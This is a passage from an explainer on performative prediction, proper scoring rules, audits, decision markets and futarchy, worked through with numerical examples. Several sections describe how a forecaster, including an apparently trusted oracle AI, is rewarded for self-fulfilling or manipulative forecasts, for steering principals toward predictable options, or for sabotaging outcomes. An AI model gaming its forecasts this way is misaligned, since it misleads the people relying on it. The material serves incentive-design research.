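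The final accuracy implies that about half of the first group took only Box B in the last round. Reversing the prediction therefore shifted behaviour by nearly 20 percentage points, equivalent to an influence of about 0.2. But no AI made predictions in these studies, and the "prediction" also decided how much money was in the box. Participants in the second group who took only Box B earned nothing that round, so they had good reason to switch. The result is good evidence that predictions can come true by changing people's incentives, as the lenders' terms do for the wind farm, but weaker evidence about forecasts that work through belief alone.

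### A choice among honest forecasts

The bank-run example has three honest forecasts, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, whereas the engineer has had only one so far. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an advisor choosing among honest forecasts (fixed points) will always prefer one at the edge of the range. With two outcomes, this means the highest or the lowest, because the expected-score curve sags in the middle and so is highest at one of its ends. An advisor restricted to honest forecasts would therefore never announce 60 per cent.

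An advisor free to give any forecast can score higher than it would with any of the three honest ones. The quadratic scores below use the example's chance of a run, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Forecast of a run | True chance once announced | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.820 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

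Forecasting that a run is certain earns the highest reward because, with these numbers, a panic makes the outcome slightly more predictable than reassurance does. Nobody designed the reward to favour a bank run, and with a slightly different f it would favour the bank's survival.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem for a highly trusted AI system that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts that prices will rise, people buy and prices rise. If it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall, so both forecasts are accurate. They point out that getting the system to choose the better forecast for humanity would require giving it the right goals, a task developers hoped to avoid by building a system that only makes predictions. A system that listed every self-consistent forecast would at least leave the choice to people.

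Some accurate predictors don't make this choice by comparing scores. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some learning procedures, which treat outcomes as given when adjusting a forecast, converge to fixed points with no bias toward the most predictable one. Which fixed point they reach depends on arbitrary factors such as where the learning began.

### When no forecast is honest

If people respond abruptly to a forecast, there may be no fixed point (a forecast that is accurate once announced). *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One group of patients has a 90 per cent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. A forecast of 90 per cent is far too high because the patients then get the care, and a forecast of 20 per cent is far too low because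 they don't.

| Forecast | Extra care | True chance of death | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | no | 0.90 | −0.16 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.71 | yes | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.20 | −0.30 |

A forecast of exactly 70 per cent scores best. It is the highest forecast that does not trigger the extra care, so 90 of every 100 such patients die, compared with 20 if the forecast had been one point higher. The predictor gains nothing from the deaths themselves, but a forecast of 70 per cent misses the actual death rate by only 20 points, whereas any forecast high enough to trigger the extra care would miss by more than 50.

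In other cases, a high forecast might lead to less care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can persuade doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm it. The paper contrasts these with a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. The hospital follows up with those at high risk, and if this works, the patients stay well and the prediction looks wrong. An accuracy score would reward the first kind of model for a death it helped to cause and penalize the second for helping patients stay well.

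Hudson notes that under ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its error, the forecast in the intensive-care example would swing back and forth across the threshold instead of settling on 70 per cent. A predictor could still arrive at the best-scoring forecast if it searched for the prediction with the highest expected score, or if its developers kept whichever of many competing models scored best. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise towards the best-scoring forecast once its predictions began to affect events.

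The hospital could avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, one of the outcome with extra care and one of the outcome without it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends scoring rules to such forecasts, although the hospital will see only the outcome of the option it chooses.

### Designing a score for forecasts with influence

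The error depends on the ratio of G′ to G″, so a principal might look for a curve that keeps this ratio small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such curves exist when there are two possible outcomes. A principal that knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence can therefore choose a proper score that keeps the error below any level it likes.

The solution is an exponential curve, G(p) = e^(Kp). G′/G″ is then 1/K at every forecast, so the error is the influence divided by K. With an influence of 0.3 and K = 30, the error is one percentage point. The engineer's best report falls from 0.675 to about 0.614, and the true chance is then about 0.604.

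However, the penalties under this score are very uneven. The penalty for a small misreport is about 150 times larger when the true chance is two-thirds than when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that it would make no sense to stake millions of dollars on a human expert's accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half, and that an AI model trained this way may forecast poorly wherever the penalties are small. They also prove that a different formula would not help, because for any proper score that guarantees a small error, the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

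An exponential score also keeps rising as the event's probability goes from 0 to 1, so the advisor always gains from making the event more likely and, given several fixed points, will choose one close to the highest. The company might welcome that when the forecast is about a wind farm's profit. For a bank run, it would use the mirror image, e^(−Kp), which makes the advisor prefer the lowest. With K = 30, the best forecast in the bank example is about 8 per cent, and the true chance is about 9 per cent.

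The near-honest solution no longer works when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the company asks for the chances of a profit, a loss and breaking even. The curve G becomes a surface over all possible forecasts. This surface has contour lines, and reshaping it can move them but not remove them. Honest forecasts on the same contour earn the same expected score. Neighbouring points on a contour also have nearly the same slope, so the advisor loses little by reporting one of them when another is true. If a false report along the contour pushes the real probabilities towards forecasts that earn a higher expected score, the advisor gains more than it loses.

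Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that, for three outcomes, every proper score has a worst-case error at least proportional to the influence. The error their proof guarantees is small, about 0.013 times the influence when the influence is weak. Their theorem therefore rules out near-perfect honesty, but some score may still be accurate enough for most purposes.

### Auditing the forecaster

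A principal could also audit the forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model in which the event has probability p before the forecast. In one version, which Chan calls drift, the announcement moves the true probability part of the way towards the forecast. In the wind farm example, the probability starts at 0.6 and drifts 30 per cent of the way to whatever the engineer announces.

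An expert pays a fine if an audit finds that the forecast was false, and larger lies are more likely to be caught. Chan proves that under a strictly proper score, no fine is large enough to make honesty optimal unless the starting probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Near the honest forecast, the expected fine grows only with the square of the lie's size, so a small lie still leaves the expert better off.

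Suppose the chance of being caught is the square of the misstatement, so that an exaggeration of 0.075 is caught about once in 180 times. Chan's formula gives an exaggeration of 0.06/(0.8 + 2c), where c is the fine. With no fine, the exaggeration is 0.075, the same as the engineer's. A fine equal to the gap between the best and worst possible scores reduces it to 0.021, and a fine ten times that size reduces it to 0.003.

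Chan's solution is to pay the expert a flat fee instead of scoring the forecast, while keeping the audits. The expert then no longer earns more when the event is predictable, and can affect the expected payment only by telling the truth to avoid fines.

This works only if the auditors can tell how far the forecast was from the starting probability, which nobody observes directly and which the principal was paying to find out. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look just as plausible as the true one. Auditors could search a bank's internal documents for the estimate its analysts really believed, but Chan doubts there is an obvious way to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The flat fee also removes the reward for learning more about the event.

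Chan also counts as honest some forecasts that the forecaster knows will be wrong. In a second version of the model, called reversion, a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win. If the candidate starts with an 80 per cent chance and the forecaster announces 80 per cent, the chance drops to about 69. The audit still rewards the forecaster for reporting the starting probability, although that forecast is not honest by the fixed-point standard.

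### Forecasters who act on the event

An advisor may be able to change an event in ways other than announcing a forecast. *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company whose employees bet, in an internal prediction market, on whether a product will launch successfully. An employee who has bet on failure could profit by sabotaging the launch. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen could likewise give someone a reason to carry one out.

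Oesterheld and colleagues find that when each trader has little weight in a market, the market's equilibrium forecast will be close to a fixed point. This limits what traders can gain by moving the price, but does not stop one from sabotaging the product. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) relates the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. When enough money depends on a single measure, people stop trying to reflect reality accurately.

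Shi and colleagues study payment schemes they call principal-aligned, which give forecasters no reason to take actions that harm the principal. Adding a bonus can make the quadratic score meet this condition for a yes-or-no event. An advisor that forecasts a probability p of a bank run scores 4p − 2 more if the run happens than if it does not, so it can gain at most 2 by causing one. A bonus of 2 whenever the bank survives removes any gain from causing a run, whatever the forecast. The score remains proper in the ordinary sense because the bonus depends only on the outcome.

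The bonus more than triples the expected payment to an advisor who believes a run has a 10 per cent chance, from 0.82 to 2.62. Shi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned scheme for n forecasters costs on the order of n times as much as one that ignores the problem.

The bonus can also make a forecast less honest when the forecast affects the event's probability. If the company pays the engineer an extra 2 whenever the wind farm makes a profit, the engineer has no reason to sabotage it and gains from every point added to its chance of success. But the easiest way to add points is to raise the forecast. The report that maximises the engineer's expected pay goes from 67.5 to 100 per cent, which raises the true chance of profit from about 62 to 72 per cent. The forecast's overstatement therefore grows from five points to 28.

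## Paying for forecasts of what each option would bring

The intensive-care unit in Hudson's example could ask for two forecasts of the death rate, one with the extra care and one without. The honest forecasts are 20 and 90 per cent, and announcing them doesn't make either one false. The unit then gives the extra care, and 20 per cent of the patients die.

A conditional forecast gives a separate forecast for each option. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij work out when it removes performativity. In their simplified Covid-19 example, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the outbreak and any other forecast lets it happen, so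 no single figure can be right. A forecaster can instead give two figures, a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both remain correct when the government acts on them.

Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance. Once the action is fixed, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome:

P(outcome | action, forecast announced) = P(outcome | action).

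This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and if no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Conversely, they also prove that a principal who knows only which things influence which can't be sure a correct forecast exists unless that causal structure guarantees forecast-invariance.

The wind farm fails the condition even after the company has chosen wind, because the lenders also read the forecast and change their terms. The company could keep the forecast private, or ask for a separate forecast for each interest rate the lenders might charge. The bank run is harder to deal with because the forecast affects the outcome through the choices of thousands of depositors. A forecast that assumed how many would withdraw their money would already assume most of what it was supposed to predict.

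### Nobody can check the forecast for a rejected option

A unit that gives its patients extra care never finds out how many of them would have died without it. The principal can score only the forecast for the option it takes, and the advisor's forecasts influence which option that is. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster can announce a terrible jam on A to send all the drivers to the more predictable Route B, then score well on B and avoid any penalty for the false claim about A.

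They give a numerical example, adapted from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One option has a 50 per cent chance of success and the other 25 per cent, and the principal takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the principal to take the first option and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who claims the first option has only a 20 per cent chance gets the principal to take the second, where the expected penalty is about 0.19. The lie halves the principal's chance of success, and it doesn't show in the principal's records because the forecast for the option taken was accurate.

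The forecaster gains here because a proper score gives higher rewards for predictable events. Boeken and colleagues describe a score that avoids this when one forecast covers several similar cases. Suppose the forecast is 20 per cent and three of ten patients die. The forecast differs from the observed rate by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. Chance alone produces some error, so the principal subtracts an estimate of that error, here 0.3 × 0.7 / 9, or about 0.023. A single result can be negative, as it is here, but the average equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. An honest forecaster therefore expects a penalty of zero whichever option the principal takes, and has no reason to push the principal towards the more predictable option. But the forecaster still loses nothing by lying about the rejected option.

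### Decision markets and the first impossibility result

In 1999 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed decision markets as a way for companies and governments to combine the knowledge of many people. A decision market runs a separate prediction market for each option. The principal compares the final forecasts, chooses the option it likes best, and cancels the bets on the others.

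*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) examines how this affects forecasters. In the model, each market opens with a forecast, and experts take turns replacing it. Each expert receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Under the quadratic score, an expert who moves a forecast from p to an honest belief q expects to earn 2(q − p)², while an expert who leaves it unchanged earns nothing.

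In their example, a project manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The markets give developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B 80 per cent. An expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80. If the expert reports them, the manager hires B and cancels the bets on A, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert raises A's forecast to 70 but pushes B's below that by pretending B is incompetent, the manager hires A and the expert expects to earn 0.02 for correcting A's forecast.

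Unlike the traffic forecaster, an expert who is paid for improving forecasts wants the principal to take the option whose forecast that expert corrected most, however poor the option is.

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm proved that if the principal always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty about every option the expert's single best report. They did find scoring rules that lead a lone expert to identify the best option and forecast it accurately, but the expert can say anything about the others as long as they look worse. A principal who needs no more than that can ask for a recommendation instead of forecasts.

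Chen and colleagues use the company choosing between solar and wind to show how much harm the lie can do. The markets put the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert says so, the company switches to wind and cancels the solar bets. The expert then earns nothing for saving the company from the worse investment, because the expert left the wind forecast unchanged.

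Suppose the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely says wind has no chance of profit. The company invests in solar, and the expert collects 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 on average for the correction. The false wind forecast costs the expert nothing because the company cancels the bets on wind. The company has a 1/3 chance of profit when it could have had 2/5, and it would have made the same investment without the expert.

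### Why every option needs a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest reporting the single best strategy only if the decision rule has full support, meaning that the principal keeps some chance of taking each option, however bad its forecast.

To prove this, suppose the company would never choose wind after some set of final forecasts, and consider two experts who agree about solar but disagree about wind. If the market ends at those forecasts, no payment depends on how wind would have turned out, so both experts expect the same pay from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. With a single expert, the rule may exclude an option after certain special reports, but these exceptions hardly help, because there is another report arbitrarily close to each one after which every option has a chance of being chosen.

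Besides randomizing its choice, the principal must divide each score by the probability it gave to the option it took, a correction called inverse-probability weighting. Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The solar and wind expert can then expect the following.

| How the company chooses and pays | Honest report | Calling wind hopeless |
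|---|---|---|
| Always takes the favourite, ordinary score | 0 | 0.222 |
| Takes the favourite 90% of the time, ordinary score | 0.022 | 0.168 |
| Takes the favourite 90% of the time, score divided by probability | 0.222 | −0.098 |

In the last row, an honest report makes wind the favourite. The company takes solar only one time in ten but then pays ten times the score, so the solar correction is still worth 2/9 on average. Calling wind hopeless makes the company much more likely to take solar, but it also shrinks the multiplier, so the correction is still worth 2/9. The company will also sometimes take wind and test the false forecast. Moving that forecast from 0.4 to 0 when the true chance is 0.4 lowers the average score by 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, so the lie earns 2/9 minus 0.32.

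The probabilities cancel, so both results hold at any odds. In effect, the expert takes part in two ordinary prediction markets, one for solar and one for wind, and expects the same pay as if both paid out. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those rarely marked.

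The company can read the final forecasts before it sets the odds of choosing each option, as long as the experts trust that every option will have some chance and that the company will scale the scores to match the odds. But the guarantee covers one report at a time, so an expert who can trade repeatedly may still mislead the others early and profit later by correcting their mistakes.

Under this scheme the experts gain nothing from the score by changing the company's choice, and Chen and colleagues assume they gain nothing from it in any other way. Suppose the engineer still owns the turbine business and gains 0.05, in the same units as the score, when the company picks wind. Making wind the favourite raises its chance of being picked from 10 to 90 per cent, which is worth 0.04 to the engineer. If solar is actually better by g, the lie that sacrifices the least score moves each forecast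 by g/2 and lowers the expected score by g² in total. The engineer will therefore lie whenever solar's advantage is less than 20 percentage points. Boutilier's deduction would cancel this stake too, provided the company knows its size.

### What the randomness costs

The company can make the chance of taking the worse option as small as it likes, but the payments grow as that chance shrinks. The next table covers the case where the expert has reported honestly, so wind is the favourite, with a 40 per cent chance of profit.

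| Chance of taking solar | Company's overall chance of profit | Expert's gain or loss if the company takes solar |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.3% | 6.7 |
| 1% | 39.9% | 67 |
| 0.1% | 40.0% | 667 |

The expert wins that amount if solar makes a loss and owes it if solar makes a profit. The average payment is 2/9 in every row, so a company that could absorb any loss would choose the smallest chance. Real companies have budgets, and Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the smallest chance a company can afford to give each option. The company divides the largest unscaled payment it might owe on that option by its budget. The largest unscaled payment on solar is 2/3, so a company with a budget of 20 must give solar at least a 1 in 30 chance. If the minimum chances for all the options add up to more than 1, no decision rule fits the budget.

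The expert must also be able to pay large penalties. In the middle row, an honest but unlucky expert owes 67 for advice worth 0.22 on average. The argument for honesty depends on the expert facing the full penalty for a false forecast, and an expert who cannot pay that much does not face it.

Large payments also give the expert a reason to interfere with the project. Once the company has drawn solar at odds of one in ten, the expert gains 6.7 if the project fails and loses 6.7 if it succeeds. The expert's stake in failure is ten times what it would have been under the ordinary score. So although the weighting removes the expert's reason to steer the choice, it strengthens the reason to influence what happens after an unlikely one.

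Whether the company can accept the randomness depends on how bad the worst option is. For solar and wind, choosing the wrong one a tenth of the time lowers profitability by less than one percentage point, while the lie would lower it by nearly seven, so the randomness is worthwhile. In the intensive-care unit, withholding the extra care from 1 per cent of the patients would cause seven more deaths for every thousand. A hospital would have to treat that as a medical experiment, and it could hardly justify one just to keep its forecaster honest.

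The experts may not believe the principal's promise to follow the random draw. Once the forecasts are in, the principal does best by skipping the draw and taking the favourite. Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a manager who might hire the slower developer at random, and call this "simply not credible behavior". If the experts expect the principal to back out, they will report as though there were no draw, and the incentive to lie returns. A company that makes hundreds of small choices, such as which version of an advertisement to run, can build a record of honouring its draws, but a board making one large investment has no such record.

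### Trading contracts instead of reporting probabilities

Most people who use prediction markets trade contracts rather than report probabilities to a scoring formula. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) design a decision market where people also trade contracts. Each contract names an option and an outcome, for instance "the company takes solar and solar makes a loss". If both happen, the contract pays 1 divided by the probability with which the company took the option. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the buyer does not get the price back.

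If solar has a one in ten chance of being chosen, the contract pays 10 when solar is chosen and makes a loss. The market's initial forecast is a 1/3 chance of a loss, so the contract's price starts at about 0.33. The expert thinks the chance is 2/3, so she values the contract at 0.1 × 2/3 × 10 = 0.67 and buys it. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders expect the same profit as under the scaled scores, and so have the same reason to be honest, only if the payout is scaled by exactly one divided by the option's chance of being chosen.

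The contracts do change who bears the risk. A trader can never lose more than the purchase price, so nobody has to collect 67 from an expert. But the solar expert loses the whole price 14 times out of 15, whereas under the scores an expert loses nothing on a forecast for a rejected option.

Whoever runs the market takes on the risk that the traders avoid. Wang and Pfeiffer work through an example with logarithmic scores, in which one trader changes the forecasts for two options. If the first option has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, their formulas give these worst cases.

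| | Scaled scores | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Most the trader can lose | 14.3 | 2.1 |
| Most the market's creator can lose | 5.7 | 17.9 |

The creator can't know the worst case in advance, because traders may buy any number of contracts on an option that later turns out to be unlikely. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest bringing in insurers, who sell bundles containing one contract on every outcome of an option. What an insurer owes then depends only on which option the draw selects, so it can take on that risk without knowing anything about solar or wind. The principal can then more easily afford to give a bad option a very small chance of selection, but must still take that option if the draw selects it.

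### When the choice itself carries information

An expert can report a conditional forecast honestly and still mislead the principal, so no penalty for lying can fix the problem. The forecast gives the chance of an outcome given that the principal takes an option, which may differ from the effect of taking it. For example, people who carry umbrellas are more likely to get rained on, but umbrellas don't cause rain.

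The problem is central to a dispute about futarchy, Hanson's name for government by decision markets. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), a post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, imagines Tesla's board asking traders to forecast the share price if it fires Elon Musk and if it keeps him. The traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they have heard a rumour that the board's chair hates Musk and would wreck the company to hurt him. If she fired him, that would suggest the rumour was true, so the honest forecast for the share price after a firing is low, even though the firing itself would raise the price.

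The chair's secret is a hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome, and the conditions for forecast-invariance exclude such factors. Anders_H had made the point in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with an example in which who rules North Korea affects both an American election and the risk of a nuclear attack. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, already listed the problem as "decision selection bias".

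Hanson answers that the bias appears only when the decision draws on information not reflected in the prices. His post *Decision Selection Bias*, last updated in January 2026, describes a case in which the decision maker knows exactly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while the traders know only a range. The conditional prices then favour keeping the executive, even though the traders' own information implies that the company should choose dismissal. He built the example to be as bad as possible, and finds that such reversals are rare when he varies the numbers. His remedies are to let insiders trade, to announce exactly when the decision will be made, or to have the prices determine the decision.

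Dynomight argues that a market can favour the worse option even when it makes the decision, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds contracts on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect someone to discover the truth about it before the market closes. If B always lands heads, they win. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A instead, and they get their money back.

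Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed what coin B was a day before the close. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (Hanson, 2025) recounts that traders priced B far above A until the reveal, and that the prices were right by the close. A commenter on Dynomight's post had given a reason to expect this. Traders can overpay safely only while a refund is likely, and a bid that would cause the organiser to flip the coin puts their own money at risk. On this view, the prices of unlikely options are unreliable, but the market may still choose correctly at the end.

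Dynomight replied with a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is one chance in 30 that the market ends at once and one in 30 that everybody learns the truth about coin B. The next event is therefore equally likely to be a flip or a revelation. While coin B has the higher price, its contract is worth

p = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × p),

where the last term is the refund. The solution is about 74 cents, so if the market ends early the organiser flips the worse coin. That mistake costs only one percentage point. But by the same equation, a trick coin with a 43 per cent chance of heads would also beat coin A, and then the mistake would cost 17.

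Hanson accepts that the prices in this case are badly biased and blames the order of events. Traders set a price, then information arrives, and then the organiser decides. He would hold a new market just before each time the organiser might act, with "wait" as a third option beside the two coins. That works if the organiser can predict those times, which is harder for a board that may have to act on the day a scandal breaks.

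Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can get traders to bid their true beliefs if the organiser cancels all bets whenever the price ends below some threshold. Two traders might agree about what happens when the bets stand but disagree about what happens when they are cancelled. Any formula gives them the same average payout for the same bid, so they will bid the same. The argument closely resembles the proof that honesty requires full support, and the same remedy works.

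Suppose the organiser uses Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts and flips the higher-priced coin 95 per cent of the time and the other coin 5 per cent of the time. If coin B always lands heads, its price rises and the organiser flips it with probability 0.95. The contract pays $1/0.95 if the coin is flipped, so it is worth $1 on average. If coin B always lands tails, the contract pays nothing and there is no refund. Before anyone knows which is true, the contract is therefore worth exactly 59 cents, one cent less than the contract on coin A. Dividing by the probability of the choice corrects for both the information behind the choice and the expert's temptation to steer it.

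In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes that a futarchy randomly reject about 5 per cent of the proposals it would otherwise accept. He prefers this form of randomness because failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He expects the random rejections to give good estimates of what happens without the change, but concedes that the estimates for adopted proposals may still be biased.

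One reader asked whether the bets would have to count only when the rejection was random, and for many proposals they would. If a proposal has an even chance of passing on its merits, random rejections make up only about one in 21 of its rejections, so they barely affect the price. If it has a 99 per cent chance, random rejections make up about five in six, and the price comes much closer to the true effect.

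Both the draw and the weighting require the principal to know how likely it is to choose each option. A board that lets the prices and a random draw decide can state those odds. If the board can overrule the result, traders have to guess when it would do so and what it would know then, and their forecasts will again reflect those guesses as well as the options' effects.

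## Paying the advisor a share of the result

Instead of asking for a forecast of every option, a company that will not choose at random can ask one advisor what to do, always follow the advice, and pay the advisor according to the outcome. Chen and colleagues suggest paying a single expert a percentage of the profit. The company then does not need to test the options it rejects, because the expert's pay does not depend on anything said about them.

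### When the decision cannot change the event

Paying an advisor for results is equivalent to paying for accuracy when the decision doesn't affect the uncertain event. Suppose the forecaster in the mayor's example gets no kickback. A ceremony in the park is worth 1 to the mayor if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while a ceremony in the hall is worth 0.5 in any weather. The mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is 0.5 or more, and pays the forecaster a tenth of the ceremony's actual worth. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 expects the park to be worth 0.7 on average and the hall 0.5, so no other report has a higher expected payment than the honest one. The payment is a proper scoring rule of the kind Dawid and Musio construct from decision problems.

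It is not strictly proper, because a report of 0.1 would also have sent the ceremony to the park. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example of how little accuracy a single decision needs. A forecaster says 40 per cent on days when the true chance of rain is 20 per cent, and 60 per cent when it is 80 per cent. The forecasts are always wrong by 20 points, but a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50 per cent loses nothing by trusting them.

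Conversely, every proper scoring rule is the payoff from some decision problem. Hu and Wu prove this by treating the choice of forecast as the decision and the score as the payoff. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) traces the result to Savage's work of 1971. A principal can also build a smooth scoring rule by combining many threshold decisions like the mayor's. The quadratic score corresponds to many mayors whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster with a small share in all their ceremonies would do best to report their exact belief, since any misreport would send some mayors to the wrong venue.

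*Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that a piece of information is worth as much under the matching scoring rule as in the decision problem, so a forecaster with a tenth of the payoff also gets a tenth of what the mayor gains when research improves the forecast. The mayor can even score a recommendation he ignores, because the weather shows what the recommended venue would have been worth. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a study of paid advice from language models, calls this a decision-value score and notes that it fails once the advice determines which outcome the principal sees.

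### When the decision changes the outcome

A company that invests in solar never learns what wind would have earned. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies how such a company can pay an expert for advice. The expert recommends an action and forecasts what will happen if the company takes it. The company follows the recommendation, observes the result, and pays the expert by a formula, called a decision scoring rule, that depends on the report and the result. The rule is proper if no other report gives the expert higher expected pay than recommending the action that is best for the company and forecasting its outcome honestly.

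The quadratic score is not a proper decision scoring rule. Suppose the company's best plan has m equally likely outcomes. An honest forecast gives each a probability of 1/m and scores 2/m − 1/m, or 1/m. Another plan is certain to end badly, and an honest forecast of that scores 1. If the best plan has four equally likely outcomes, the expert can forecast honestly and still earn four times as much by recommending the plan that is certain to fail.

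No other formula can fully fix this. Suppose wind is certain to return 50, while solar has an even chance of returning 0 or 100. Both have an expected value (probability-weighted average) of 50, so a company that cares only about expected value is indifferent between them. If the expert earned more from an honest report on wind than from one on solar, the expert would still recommend wind even if solar were slightly better. Honest reports on equally good plans must therefore earn the same.

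This limits how much detail the company can pay for. Say a third plan is equally likely to turn out like wind or like solar, so it has a 25 per cent chance of returning 0, a 50 per cent chance of returning 50 and a 25 per cent chance of returning 100. It is also worth 50, so an honest report on it must earn the same as an honest report on wind or solar. If the expert gives this blended forecast for wind or for solar, its average pay across the two must therefore equal the honest pay. It can't earn more than the honest pay on either plan, or the expert would gain by lying, so it must earn exactly the honest pay on both. The expert loses nothing by claiming that wind, which is certain to return 50, has a 25 per cent chance of returning nothing.

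Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, in general, besides the recommendation itself, a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended plan's expected value, not about its variance or its chance of total loss. If the plan has only two possible results, such as a profit and a loss of fixed size, the expected value determines their probabilities. The company can still use the Brier score for anything it will observe that the decision does not affect, such as the weather in the mayor's case.

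### Selling shares in the project

The payment must also follow a straight line when plotted against the company's result. Suppose one plan has an even chance of a result of 0 or 100, which averages 50 for the company. If the company paid the square of the result, that plan would earn the expert 5,000 on average, while a guaranteed 60 would earn only 3,600 despite being better for the company. If it paid the square root, the same plan would earn the expert 5 on average, while a guaranteed 40 would earn 6.3 despite being worse for the company. Only a straight line ranks every pair of plans as the company does, and it must not slope downwards, or the expert would gain from worse results.

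The slope and height of the line can depend on the value v that the expert reports. The payment after a result y is then

n(v) × y − c(v),

which is what someone would receive after buying n(v) shares in the project for a total price of c(v). Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper decision scoring rule has this form, apart from edge cases, and that the price of each additional share must not fall as the expert buys more. If the price rises steadily, an expert who recommends a plan worth 60 keeps buying until the next share costs 60, and the size of the purchase reveals the expert's estimate. The company must also use the same price list for every plan.

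In the simplest example, the expert receives v × y − v²/2, where v is the reported value and y is the result. Reporting v amounts to buying v shares of the result, where each extra share costs as much as the number already bought. Suppose solar is worth 60 on average and wind 40.

| Plan recommended | Value reported | Price of the shares | Expected payout | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, worth 60 | 40 | 800 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
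| Solar, worth 60 | 60 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Solar, worth 60 | 80 | 3,200 | 4,800 | 1,600 |
| Wind, worth 40 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Wind, worth 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 600 |

For a plan worth w, the expected gain is w²/2 − (v − w)²/2. The first term gives the expert a reason to find the best plan, and the second penalizes the expert for misstating its value. The company can scale the payments to suit its budget. If results are in millions of dollars and each share is one ten-thousandth of the project, the honest expert buys 0.6 per cent of the project and expects to gain $180,000.

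When the result is 1 for a profit and 0 for a loss, this rule is an ordinary scoring rule for the probability of a profit. Multiplying the payment by four and adding 1 gives the quadratic score plus a bonus of 2 for a profit, which is the payment that removed the engineer's reason to sabotage the wind farm. If lenders read the forecast, the engineer will again report that a profit is certain. The company therefore has to keep the forecast private or pay a fixed share without asking for a forecast.

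### Principals who want something other than the highest average

Some principals care about more than the average result. Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, some scoring rule always leads a risk-neutral expert to recommend the principal's favourite plan if and only if a convex function can represent the principal's preferences over probability distributions. A convex function never gives a mixture of two plans a higher value than both of them. Expected value has this property because a mixture's expected value lies between those of its parts.

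A council with one grant and two equally deserving towns might not meet the condition, because it may prefer drawing lots to giving the money to either town outright. No payment based on the result can give an expert a reason to recommend the draw, because the expert would earn at most the average of the payments for the two towns, and recommending one of the towns would pay at least that much.

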